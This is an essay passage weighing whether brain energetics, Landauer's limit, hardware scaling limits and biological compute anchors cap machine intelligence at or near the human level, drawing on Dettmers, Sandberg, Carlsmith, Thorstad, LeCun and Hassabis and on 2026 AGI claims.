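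Altman made a similar point in February 2026, when an interviewer in India asked him about AI's energy use. He said that training a human takes energy too, because a person needs about twenty years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, to get smart. He also counted the evolution of everyone who came before. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a trained person use to answer the same question, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

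He is right that the brain's own 5 megawatt-hours leave out most of the energy needed to produce an educated adult. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that figures for intelligence per joule are meaningful only if people state what they count. A whole person uses about 100 watts, so a twenty-year upbringing takes around 17.5 megawatt-hours of food energy. Meta's training run used about 1,200 times that. Including farming, heating and schools would raise the human total, and including chip factories and cooling would raise the machine's.

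The energy used by evolution is harder to assign. Altman counts it towards people, but a language model learns from text that evolved brains wrote, so it belongs on both sides of the comparison or on neither. Copying gives the machine an advantage, because one training run serves every user, whereas every child has to learn from the start. If Llama 3.1 could have done the work of more than about 1,200 educated adults, and done it as well as they did, training it would have taken less energy than training them.

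### Landauer's limit

All these figures describe brains and machines as they are. Physics also sets a minimum. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost in energy. To erase a bit is to force a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 into one known state. The cell then has fewer possible states than before, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the cell has lost. They gain it as heat, and the least possible amount is

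E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this comes to 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At that price, 20 watts would pay for 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. (Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²², because he starts from a cost per bit that is less than half the correct one.)

That would allow each of the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, about 8 million erasures a second. Sandberg compares this with the arithmetic needed to simulate a synapse. The standard detailed equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour take about 1.2 million arithmetic operations per second for each simulated part. If every operation erased more than seven bits, a perfectly efficient computer at body temperature would need more than 20 watts to simulate every synapse with these equations. A simpler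 set of equations reproduces much of the same behaviour with about a hundredth of the arithmetic, and a computer using it would stay well below the limit. The limit therefore matters mainly to engineers who want to copy the brain in fine detail.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle use less energy. Such machines would have to run slowly, and correcting their errors would still use energy.

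How close the brain comes to the limit depends on how much information it erases, and estimates of that differ enormously. In Sandberg's simple mathematical model, a neuron erases about one bit each time it fires. A hundred billion neurons that each fire once a second would then erase 10¹¹ bits a second, which requires at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. By this estimate, the brain uses tens of billions of times more energy than it has to.

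In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) estimate that the brain operates close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. They model groups of neurons that fire in long repeating patterns, and treat each new stretch of a pattern as erasing the one before. On their highest estimate of the brain's computing power, the minimum power required is 2.37 watts. They take the brain's actual use for computing and communication to be about 3 watts, which would make it 79% efficient.

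Ma and Guo's minimum implies that each neuron erases about nine billion bits a second. That is hard to believe, because a neuron fires only a few times a second and a spike timed to the nearest thousandth of a second carries only about ten bits. It isn't clear how other neurons could read much more than that. Ma and Guo call their minimum a rough reference. Sandberg's figure of one bit per spike comes from a very simple model and may well be too low, but the truth is probably much nearer to his end of the range.

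Even if Ma and Guo were right, their claim would not be an obstacle for machines. They calculate that modern computers use about a billion times the minimum energy needed for their own operations, so chips could still become much more efficient, although no known manufacturing method would get them most of the way to that minimum.

Landauer's limit also gives a price per bit without saying how many bits a thought has to erase. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to connect the two with a formula for the least power per unit of intelligence:

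power ÷ intelligence ≥ (kT ln 2 × F) ÷ (α × τ)

Here F is the factor by which real hardware's energy use exceeds the ideal, τ is the length of time, and α is the amount of intelligence that each irreversible operation yields. Nobody has measured α, so engineers can't yet use the formula to calculate how many watts a machine needs.

### Dettmers's case against chips

Dettmers has worked for years on getting large AI models to run on modest hardware. While he was a doctoral student he set out his case on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as tim_dettmers. The brain, he wrote, computes many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will, and does so on about 20 watts. He gave several reasons why engineers could not build anything like it in silicon:

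- Heat can leave a chip only through its surface, so a block of silicon as dense as a brain would overheat.
- Manufacturers can't reliably make deep three-dimensional structures. Even memory with a couple of extra layers has so many defects that it is barely worth producing.
- No component can be smaller than an atom, and the number of flaws grows as the printed features shrink.
- The larger a chip's fast memory is, the slower it becomes.
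- Signals can't travel faster than light, and networks between chips scale badly, so a cluster eventually gets too large to gain anything from more chips.

He expected the industry to hit all these limits within a couple of years. Until then, he thought hardware could yield at most two more orders of magnitude, and networks that spread better over many chips another one or two. He saw quantum computers as the only real hope, and if they failed he put the chance of AGI at zero. But he required AGI to never make silly mistakes. He thought a machine that only had to solve problems better than people on average could succeed much sooner.

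Chalmers's reply to the quantum theories, that engineers could build with whatever the brain uses, would apply here too. Dettmers anticipated this reply and rejected it. He argued that to build a brain biologically, people would have to understand it protein by protein, and their instruments are too large to measure so many tiny things packed so closely together. This is the weakest part of his case, because brains evolved, and still grow in embryos, without anyone measuring their proteins. Biological computing may stay out of engineers' reach for a very long time, but the obstacle he describes is a lack of knowledge and tools, which no law of physics makes permanent.

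Dettmers's later essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), bases its argument mostly on the limits of memory. A processor has to bring distant data close before it can use them. Chips keep small, fast stores of data beside the computing units and larger ones farther away, which are slower because of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Dettmers argues that an engineer could easily design a chip that does 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second, but the memory couldn't supply it with numbers fast enough. The 64,000-fold gap between adding two numbers and fetching them supports him on this point.

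He also thinks GPUs have nearly stopped improving. He says their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-time improvements, such as storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and then in 4. Each halving lets a chip handle about twice as many numbers, but almost no further halving is possible. He expected gains from connecting the chips in a rack more cleverly to run out in 2026 or 2027. Because each equal step of progress takes exponentially more computing, and chips no longer get exponentially cheaper, in December 2025 he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

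Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days. Fu also works for Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips that answer users' questions often use less than 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers had hardly begun. The models of 2025 had also been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs could do.

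Fu's numbers show that there is room to improve, and how much. A training run that uses 20% of its chips' capacity can gain at most a factor of five from perfect use, and 4-bit numbers might double that. Training runs grew four- or fivefold a year in the early 2020s, so a tenfold gain equals about a year and a half of growth at that pace. Some of that gain may be impossible to achieve, because chips often sit idle until data arrives, which is the bottleneck Dettmers describes. Fu gives good reasons to expect a later limit than Dettmers does, but he doesn't show that there is no limit.

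The couple of years that Dettmers allowed in his LessWrong comment have passed, and AI models have improved far more than he expected. One year has passed of the possible two in his 2025 forecast, and the leading systems kept improving during it at the pace Williams describes. Data centre construction has not slowed either. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 60 gigawatts of data centres were under construction and expected more than 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027.

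So the one-year version of Dettmers's forecast was wrong, and the two-year version stays open until December 2027. His hardware claim is harder to judge. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a new GPU, Rubin, and said that its memory can deliver 22 terabytes a second, against 8 for the previous generation. That is a large gain at the bottleneck he stresses, but he had allowed for better memory of this type. His claim also concerns performance for the price, which can't be judged from a specification sheet. Some of the year's progress also came from better methods, which he had warned might overtake scaling.

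His title claims more than the hardware argument can support. He defines AGI to include physical work, and one of his reasons for ruling it out is that data for training robots costs too much to collect. He doesn't doubt that AI is useful. In January, he and Fu appeared together on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu said that AI agents could already help with some of the hardest programming he knew, and Dettmers advised listeners to use agents or be left behind.

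### Does a machine have to be as efficient as a brain?

Even if Dettmers is right that silicon will never pack in computation as densely as a brain does, a machine can be larger than a brain and use more power. A computing cluster that draws 20 megawatts uses a million times the brain's 20 watts, and the 60 gigawatts of clusters under construction in 2026 would draw as much power as three billion brains.

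Signals take longer to cross a machine that fills a large building, but the delay is tiny by the brain's standards. The fastest nerve fibres carry impulses at about 120 metres a second, while light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A signal can cross a 200-metre hall in a millionth of a second, about a thousandth of the time a single nerve impulse lasts. Distance would therefore not hold back a machine that worked at the brain's pace. It is a problem for chips because they take billions of steps a second and lose time whenever data arrives late. These delays make them expensive to run, but don't mean they couldn't keep up with a brain.

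In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss raised an objection based on energy use. He estimated that a computer with the computing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with 10 watts for the brain. Closing that gap would take forty doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg wrote his paper in reply, pointing out that Krauss's figure implies far more computing than most estimates of what the brain does, and that efficiency had been doubling about twice as fast as Krauss assumed.

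Sandberg's main objection was that a person and a machine don't necessarily use the same amount of energy for the same task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour, because the brain has to represent each item in a slow, roundabout way suited to general thinking, while the computer handles it directly. So the brain's energy use is, in his words, "merely a proof of existence" of systems that efficient, and others might do the same mental work with far less energy or far more. The world generates only about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so every AI system now in use, including those that have proved famous theorems, runs on much less power than Krauss thought a single mind would need.

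Stiefel and Coggan (2023) worked out the objection in much more detail in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They estimated how much power an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine far more intelligent than people, would need if it ran on present-day chips. They started with the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in ten million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than a real brain.

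From this they concluded that brains are 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as computers, and they put that number into what they call the Erasi equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain (12 watts), f is the efficiency gap, G is the number of people the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. The calculation uses three for s because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The machine would need about 8 × 10²⁴ watts to outdo all eight billion people and about 10¹⁵ watts to outdo one person, which is still roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

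The paper's figures of 2.7 gigawatts and 12 watts give a ratio about a quarter as large as the one it uses. Correcting this slip still leaves the answer at about 200 times American capacity. More importantly, the paper concedes that a machine that reproduced what neurons do without the biological detail might be a thousand times more efficient. With that saving and the corrected ratio, a machine three times as capable as one person would need about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of American capacity. That is still a huge amount of power for one machine, but it contradicts the paper's statement that any reasonable assumptions lead to a figure orders of magnitude beyond what a large industrial nation has.

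The deeper problem is that they equate the energy required for intelligence with the energy required to simulate living tissue. The same method would estimate the energy needed to add two numbers by simulating a person who adds them in their head. The answer would be gigawatts for several hours, although a pocket calculator can add them with almost no energy.

Stiefel and Coggan reply that equal intelligence takes equal computation on any machine, and that clever programming can't get around this. They compare it to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it. But the work needed to pull a cart depends only on force and distance, while no known law fixes the number of operations needed to prove a theorem or plan a journey, and better algorithms regularly reduce it. They may be right that some human abilities need something close to the brain's full complexity,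 but they assume this without showing it.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. They don't regard superintelligence as impossible in principle, and they suggest that engineers might achieve it with large organic molecules that follow the brain's design principles. The limit they describe would therefore apply to one kind of hardware, and they point to the brain as evidence that another kind could exceed it.

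Efficiency still greatly affects cost. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case where every human-level robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs. At 700 watts each, the chips for one robot would draw 7 megawatts, and at eight cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity alone would cost $560 an hour. Human-level AI would then be possible, but too expensive to replace more than a few workers.

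### Chips that imitate neurons

Some engineers are trying to close the gap by copying more of the brain's design. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* argues that current AI already needs exponentially more energy for very small gains. Neuromorphic chips take two main ideas from the brain. They keep memory beside the circuits that use it, so less data has to move, and in many designs an artificial neuron uses power only when a signal reaches it.

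The largest systems have passed a billion artificial neurons. Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024, with 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China presented a system with more than two billion neurons that runs on about 2,000 watts. Hala Point uses around 2.3 microwatts per neuron, about ten thousand times as much as the brain. Intel says it can run its neurons twenty times faster than living ones, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 500. But its neurons are also far simpler than real ones, so even that figure understates the brain's advantage in efficiency.

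The gains over ordinary chips have been smaller on useful tasks. IBM reported in 2023 that its NorthPole chip, which puts all its memory next to its computing units, recognised images using about a twenty-fifth of the energy of a comparable GPU. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a small language model on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. It produced text up to three times as fast as a similar model on a small GPU, using half the energy. Their model had 370 million adjustable numbers, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

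These results suggest that organising memory and signals as the brain does can save energy in silicon too, although nobody has come near the brain's efficiency or trained a leading AI model on neuromorphic hardware. Developers train large networks with methods that suit GPUs, which do the same arithmetic on huge blocks of numbers at once, and so far they have found it easier to buy more electricity than to change the chips.

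## Is human intelligence itself a ceiling?

The brain is evidence only for abilities that brains have. It shows that matter can learn a language or prove a theorem, but not that matter can do these things a thousand times better than people do. Anyone who cites the brain to predict machines far more capable than people therefore also assumes something else, usually that human intelligence is far below what physics allows. That assumption may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

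It also assumes that "the human level" is a definite level. In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't search through enough possible moves or hold them in memory.

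Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in what it learns, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He regards both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines in this sense.

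LeCun supports his view with a counting argument. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns. Now consider all the rules that sort those patterns into "yes" and "no", such as "yes if there is a face". A rule gives one of two answers for every pattern, so there are

2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules.

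A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, then 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all, and a brain can embody

at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) rules.

The exponent in the first number has about 300,000 digits, while the exponent in the second has 16. Brains can therefore compute almost none of the possible rules.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical machine. A network with a million times as many connections as a brain would also cover a negligible share of the possible rules. Nearly all the rules that brains miss have no pattern, so stating one would require listing its answer to every possible input, and nobody has any use for such a rule. The count shows that neither brains nor machines are universal, but it doesn't show which are better at the tasks people care about.

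LeCun also imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. No information would be lost, yet LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual part of the brain connect mostly to their neighbours, so they need signals from neighbouring points in the scene to arrive side by side. Nobody has tried the experiment, but his prediction is plausible, and it describes a real specialisation with a practical drawback.

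Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is hard to dispute in principle, because a patient person with enough paper can carry out any program step by step. But a cheap home computer with unlimited memory could do that too, and nobody would call it intelligent. Being able to run every program is also different from being able to find the right one for a problem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues in reply that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

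Hassabis points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Human abilities therefore extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them.

The second step of the argument from the brain, that the brain produces general intelligence, can stand as worded if Hassabis is right, but not if LeCun is. The argument still works without the word "general", because the brain produces whatever intelligence people have, and human-level AI only has to match that.

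LeCun's view also makes a ceiling at the human level less likely. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but almost none to improve chess or algebra. If brains come close to a physical limit anywhere, it is probably in skills such as sight and movement, which people share with cats.

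Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject a single scale of intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments, and any way of weighting them into one score would be arbitrary. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others. If so, there may be no single moment when a machine passes the human level, and it makes more sense to look for a ceiling on each ability separately.

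### Why brains are not bigger or faster

Birth and feeding limit the size of the human brain, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and its parents have to supply its food. The brain uses about 65% of a newborn's energy, according to *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011). Even if evolution solved those problems, signals in a larger brain would have farther to travel, and nerve fibres would have to be thicker to carry them faster. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Thicker fibres also take up more space and push the parts of the brain farther apart, which cancels some of the gain.

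Making neurons smaller doesn't solve the problem either. A neuron fires when protein valves called ion channels open and let charged atoms through. Heat can open a channel at random, so a nerve fibre needs many channels to keep these random openings from causing false signals. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that fibres less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide have too few. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Laughlin concluded that the thinnest fibres are close to the physical limit.

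Other biologists gave *Scientific American* more reasons to doubt that brains will improve much. Gerhard Roth noted that the very different brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals share the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell and memory. When evolution reaches the same solution several times, there may be little left to improve. Laughlin thought brains were more likely to face diminishing returns, with each addition bringing a smaller benefit, than a hard limit like the speed of light.

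Although this evidence counts against much better brains, it makes much better machines more plausible. If brains stopped growing because of pelvis size, food supply and noisy proteins, the human level of intelligence reflects the materials evolution had to work with. Heinrich Reichert, a neurobiologist at the University of Basel, compared evolution to someone building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts, because it can't start again from scratch. Engineers can start again, though they still face a trade-off between information, noise and energy. That trade-off applies to transistors as well as neurons, but there's no reason why it should stop machines at the same point as brains.

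Size alone doesn't guarantee intelligence. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times larger than a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Primates did better because their neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Larger machines will think better only if their designers find an arrangement that makes good use of the extra size.

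### Copies, speed and Hinton's change of mind

Differences between people suggest that small changes in a brain can have a large effect on intelligence. Everyone's brain has nearly the same design, but a few people make discoveries that most of us struggle to follow. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues found that people whose brain regions communicate through fewer intermediate stops tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore's group found a similar link with working memory in 29 volunteers. These studies show only correlations, and upbringing also makes people differ. The range of human ability does show that an average brain is well below the limit and that evolution didn't need a new kind of organ to produce an exceptional one, though it can't show that anything above that range is possible.

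Machines, unlike brains, can be copied and sped up. If engineers built a machine as good as a competent mathematician, they could run a thousand copies of it, and a copy running ten times faster than the mathematician would do forty years' work in four. People working together at universities already achieve more than one person could, so it takes only a modest further assumption to expect the copies together to outperform any individual. Speed and numbers might not produce ideas of a different quality, though, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't learn algebra.

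Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, thinks the difference is more than speed. In an October 2023 panel discussion published by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT (CBMM, 2023), he said that he had been looking that spring for ways to make AI use less energy by copying the brain's analogue computing. He came to suspect that the digital networks he was trying to improve were already better than brains, because they store much more knowledge in far fewer connections. Engineers can also make many copies of a network that behave identically, whereas every brain is wired differently. Another panellist, Pietro Perona, added that one machine can send what it has learned directly to another, which people can't do.

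Hinton concluded that digital networks are probably "just a better form of intelligence", which could not evolve because it needs more energy than animals can get from food. For fifty years he had believed that AI would work better if it were more like the brain, but he no longer did.

Hinton presented this as his current belief, and his evidence on knowledge was stronger than his evidence on thinking. A language model that has read millions of books can know more facts than anyone without reasoning better. But his suggestion removes one reason for thinking that people are near the top, which is that evolution, with all its time, produced nothing cleverer. If the better design needs a power station, evolution's failure to produce it is very weak evidence of a ceiling. His view also makes the brain a less useful guide to machine intelligence, because different forms of intelligence may have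 different limits.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Even if machines can become much more intelligent than people, they may do so slowly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the prediction that AI systems will then improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks predictions of such growth need extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect much less growth.

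One reason progress gets harder is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. In chip making, the same research effort produced about one-eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971, so chip makers kept improving their products only by enormously increasing that effort. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it.

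A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of the time without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For example, an AI might design a new chip in an afternoon, but building the factory to make it could still take years.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration and found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in each field.

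The chess result depends on the scale used to measure skill. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, every 400 points of advantage multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in that ratio. Linear gains in Elo were also enough to take chess programs past every human player.

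Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that had consistently grown exponentially. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete is now a good candidate, based on the figures Williams cites. Thorstad could fairly reply that two years of rapid growth don't show that the growth will last, and that spending on computing grew exponentially too. He compares such forecasts to a famous model of world population that predicted an infinite population by 2026.

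His argument weighs strongly against sudden, explosive growth, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. An ability that improves more slowly every year can still improve indefinitely. His reasons also don't imply that progress would slow at the human level in particular. Easy ideas could run out well below that level or far above it.

### Lambert on rapid but uneven progress

The AI researcher Lambert (2026) wrote *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* in October, after several of the year's most striking results. He agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He also expects AI to automate much of the research behind the first stage of training models like today's within two or three years. But he thinks this will make models cheaper and experiments easier, not make the models "dramatically different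 in nature".

Lambert's reasons concern what people can measure. An AI agent that tries to make a network train faster can check after every attempt whether the speed rose. Agents can therefore keep improving the whole process until it comes close to what the chips can deliver, and Lambert expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to fall almost exponentially. Ideas for new kinds of models are much harder to score. He allows that AI might not become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and coding. In biology and chemistry, he expects it to find many connections between specialised fields whose researchers rarely meet, which could mean a new era of discovery or just faster progress along the present path.

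Lambert forecasts a limit on a method. If he is right, AI will improve much faster where a computer can check the answer than where it can't. People develop good judgement about research ideas without an automatic score for each one, so it is physically possible to learn that skill without such scores. As agents make experiments cheaper, they can also test many more ideas, which might make up for poor judgement about which ones to try.

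### The record of 2026

In January, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Hassabis considered the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Eight months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there".

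Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang had made the same announcement earlier in the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to look at the evidence instead of taking their word for it.

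A scholarly group that promotes research on AGI compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a threshold, and that researchers have never agreed on a test. Its comparison includes these results:

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra's score |
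|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve very hard mathematical problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer expert questions from many fields | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | automate work tasks | 41.4% |

ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant of these to the dispute over generality. The system receives no instructions in words and has to discover the goal of each environment by acting in it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning from one step to the next, so most of its failures seem to have come from losing that reasoning. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity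 "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's view that today's language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without training for it. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing that ability. He could still object that practice on similar puzzles prepared the model, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

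The mathematical results are harder to dismiss. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An unreleased model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra alone may not have every ability that OpenAI's models have between them, but that hardly matters here, because either way a machine found the proof. People might have found it eventually, so it doesn't show that machines can reach truths that human minds can't. But Williams notes that a mathematician working with Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Together, the two proofs are strong evidence that machines need not stop at the level of the best human mathematicians.

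It is less clear that machines have matched people across the board. GPT-6 Astra's lower scores were on both practical work and expert questions, though a person wouldn't score 100% on every test either. Researchers have not yet tried the model on some of the proposed tests. The record so far fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of strange intelligence well. It fits less well with Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialists would beat generalists, since a general-purpose model solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. They might answer that a specialist with the same resources would have done even better.

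### What the brain can still show

If Huang and Brockman are right, a working machine already shows that machines can match people, and the argument from the brain is no longer needed for that purpose. Otherwise, it still applies to whatever people do better than machines. Suppose AI stopped improving tomorrow and still couldn't learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice or handle an ordinary office job without supervision. People do both, so physics doesn't rule them out, and a machine could in principle do them with a different method or different hardware.

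The brain provides no such reassurance about a stall above the human level. If AI systems became ten times better than the best mathematicians and then stopped improving, nobody could point to an animal that does better. The cause might be the method, the cost or the problems. Some tasks have a limit that no intelligence can pass, such as noughts and crosses, where a player who never makes a mistake can't improve. Nobody knows where such limits lie for most of science, and researchers would have to study the problems instead of the brain to find them.

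## How much computing do the brain and its evolution suggest is needed?

A machine can make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity, but it still has to do enough arithmetic. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much from the brain's rate of computing, from the computing a brain does while a person grows up, and from the computing nervous systems did during the evolution that led to humans. They call these estimates biological anchors.

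### How fast does a brain compute?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know when AI might match people. As part of that work, its researcher Carlsmith (2020) estimated in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. His estimates don't assume that brains do arithmetic as computers do.

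The method Carlsmith trusts most starts by counting signals. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike somewhere between once every ten seconds and twice a second, which makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. For each signal, a computer must calculate the effect on the receiving neuron. The low count with one operation per signal gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high count with fifty operations per signal gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith considers this whole range plausible, though he found the reasons to go lower stronger than the reasons to go higher.

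Another method is to take the computing a machine already uses to do the job of one part of the brain, and scale it up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second. Researchers can compare the visual cortex with networks that recognise images in a similar way. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

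The brain's energy supply suggests an upper bound on its computing. At Landauer's limit, 20 watts could power about 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, so if each operation erased several bits, a brain could do only about 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain.

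His central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he thinks is more likely than not to be enough. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who talked to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also notes that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing would be enough than to show that less would not be.

In 2020, ten chips at about $10,000 each could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, supplies about that much by itself. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. That equals 700,000 brains by Carlsmith's central figure, or 7,000 by the top of his range. The data centre's power capacity is about 1.1 gigawatts, which at the central figure is nearly 1,600 watts for each brain's worth of computing, about eighty times what a brain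 uses.

Carlsmith points out that besides doing arithmetic fast, a computer must store the information it needs and move it around quickly, which is the bottleneck that worries Dettmers. A network must also be trained before it can be used, and Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about a billion times as much arithmetic to train as it needs to classify one picture.

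### A lifetime of computing

To estimate the cost of training from the brain, one can add up what a brain computes on the way to adulthood. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central rate the total is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

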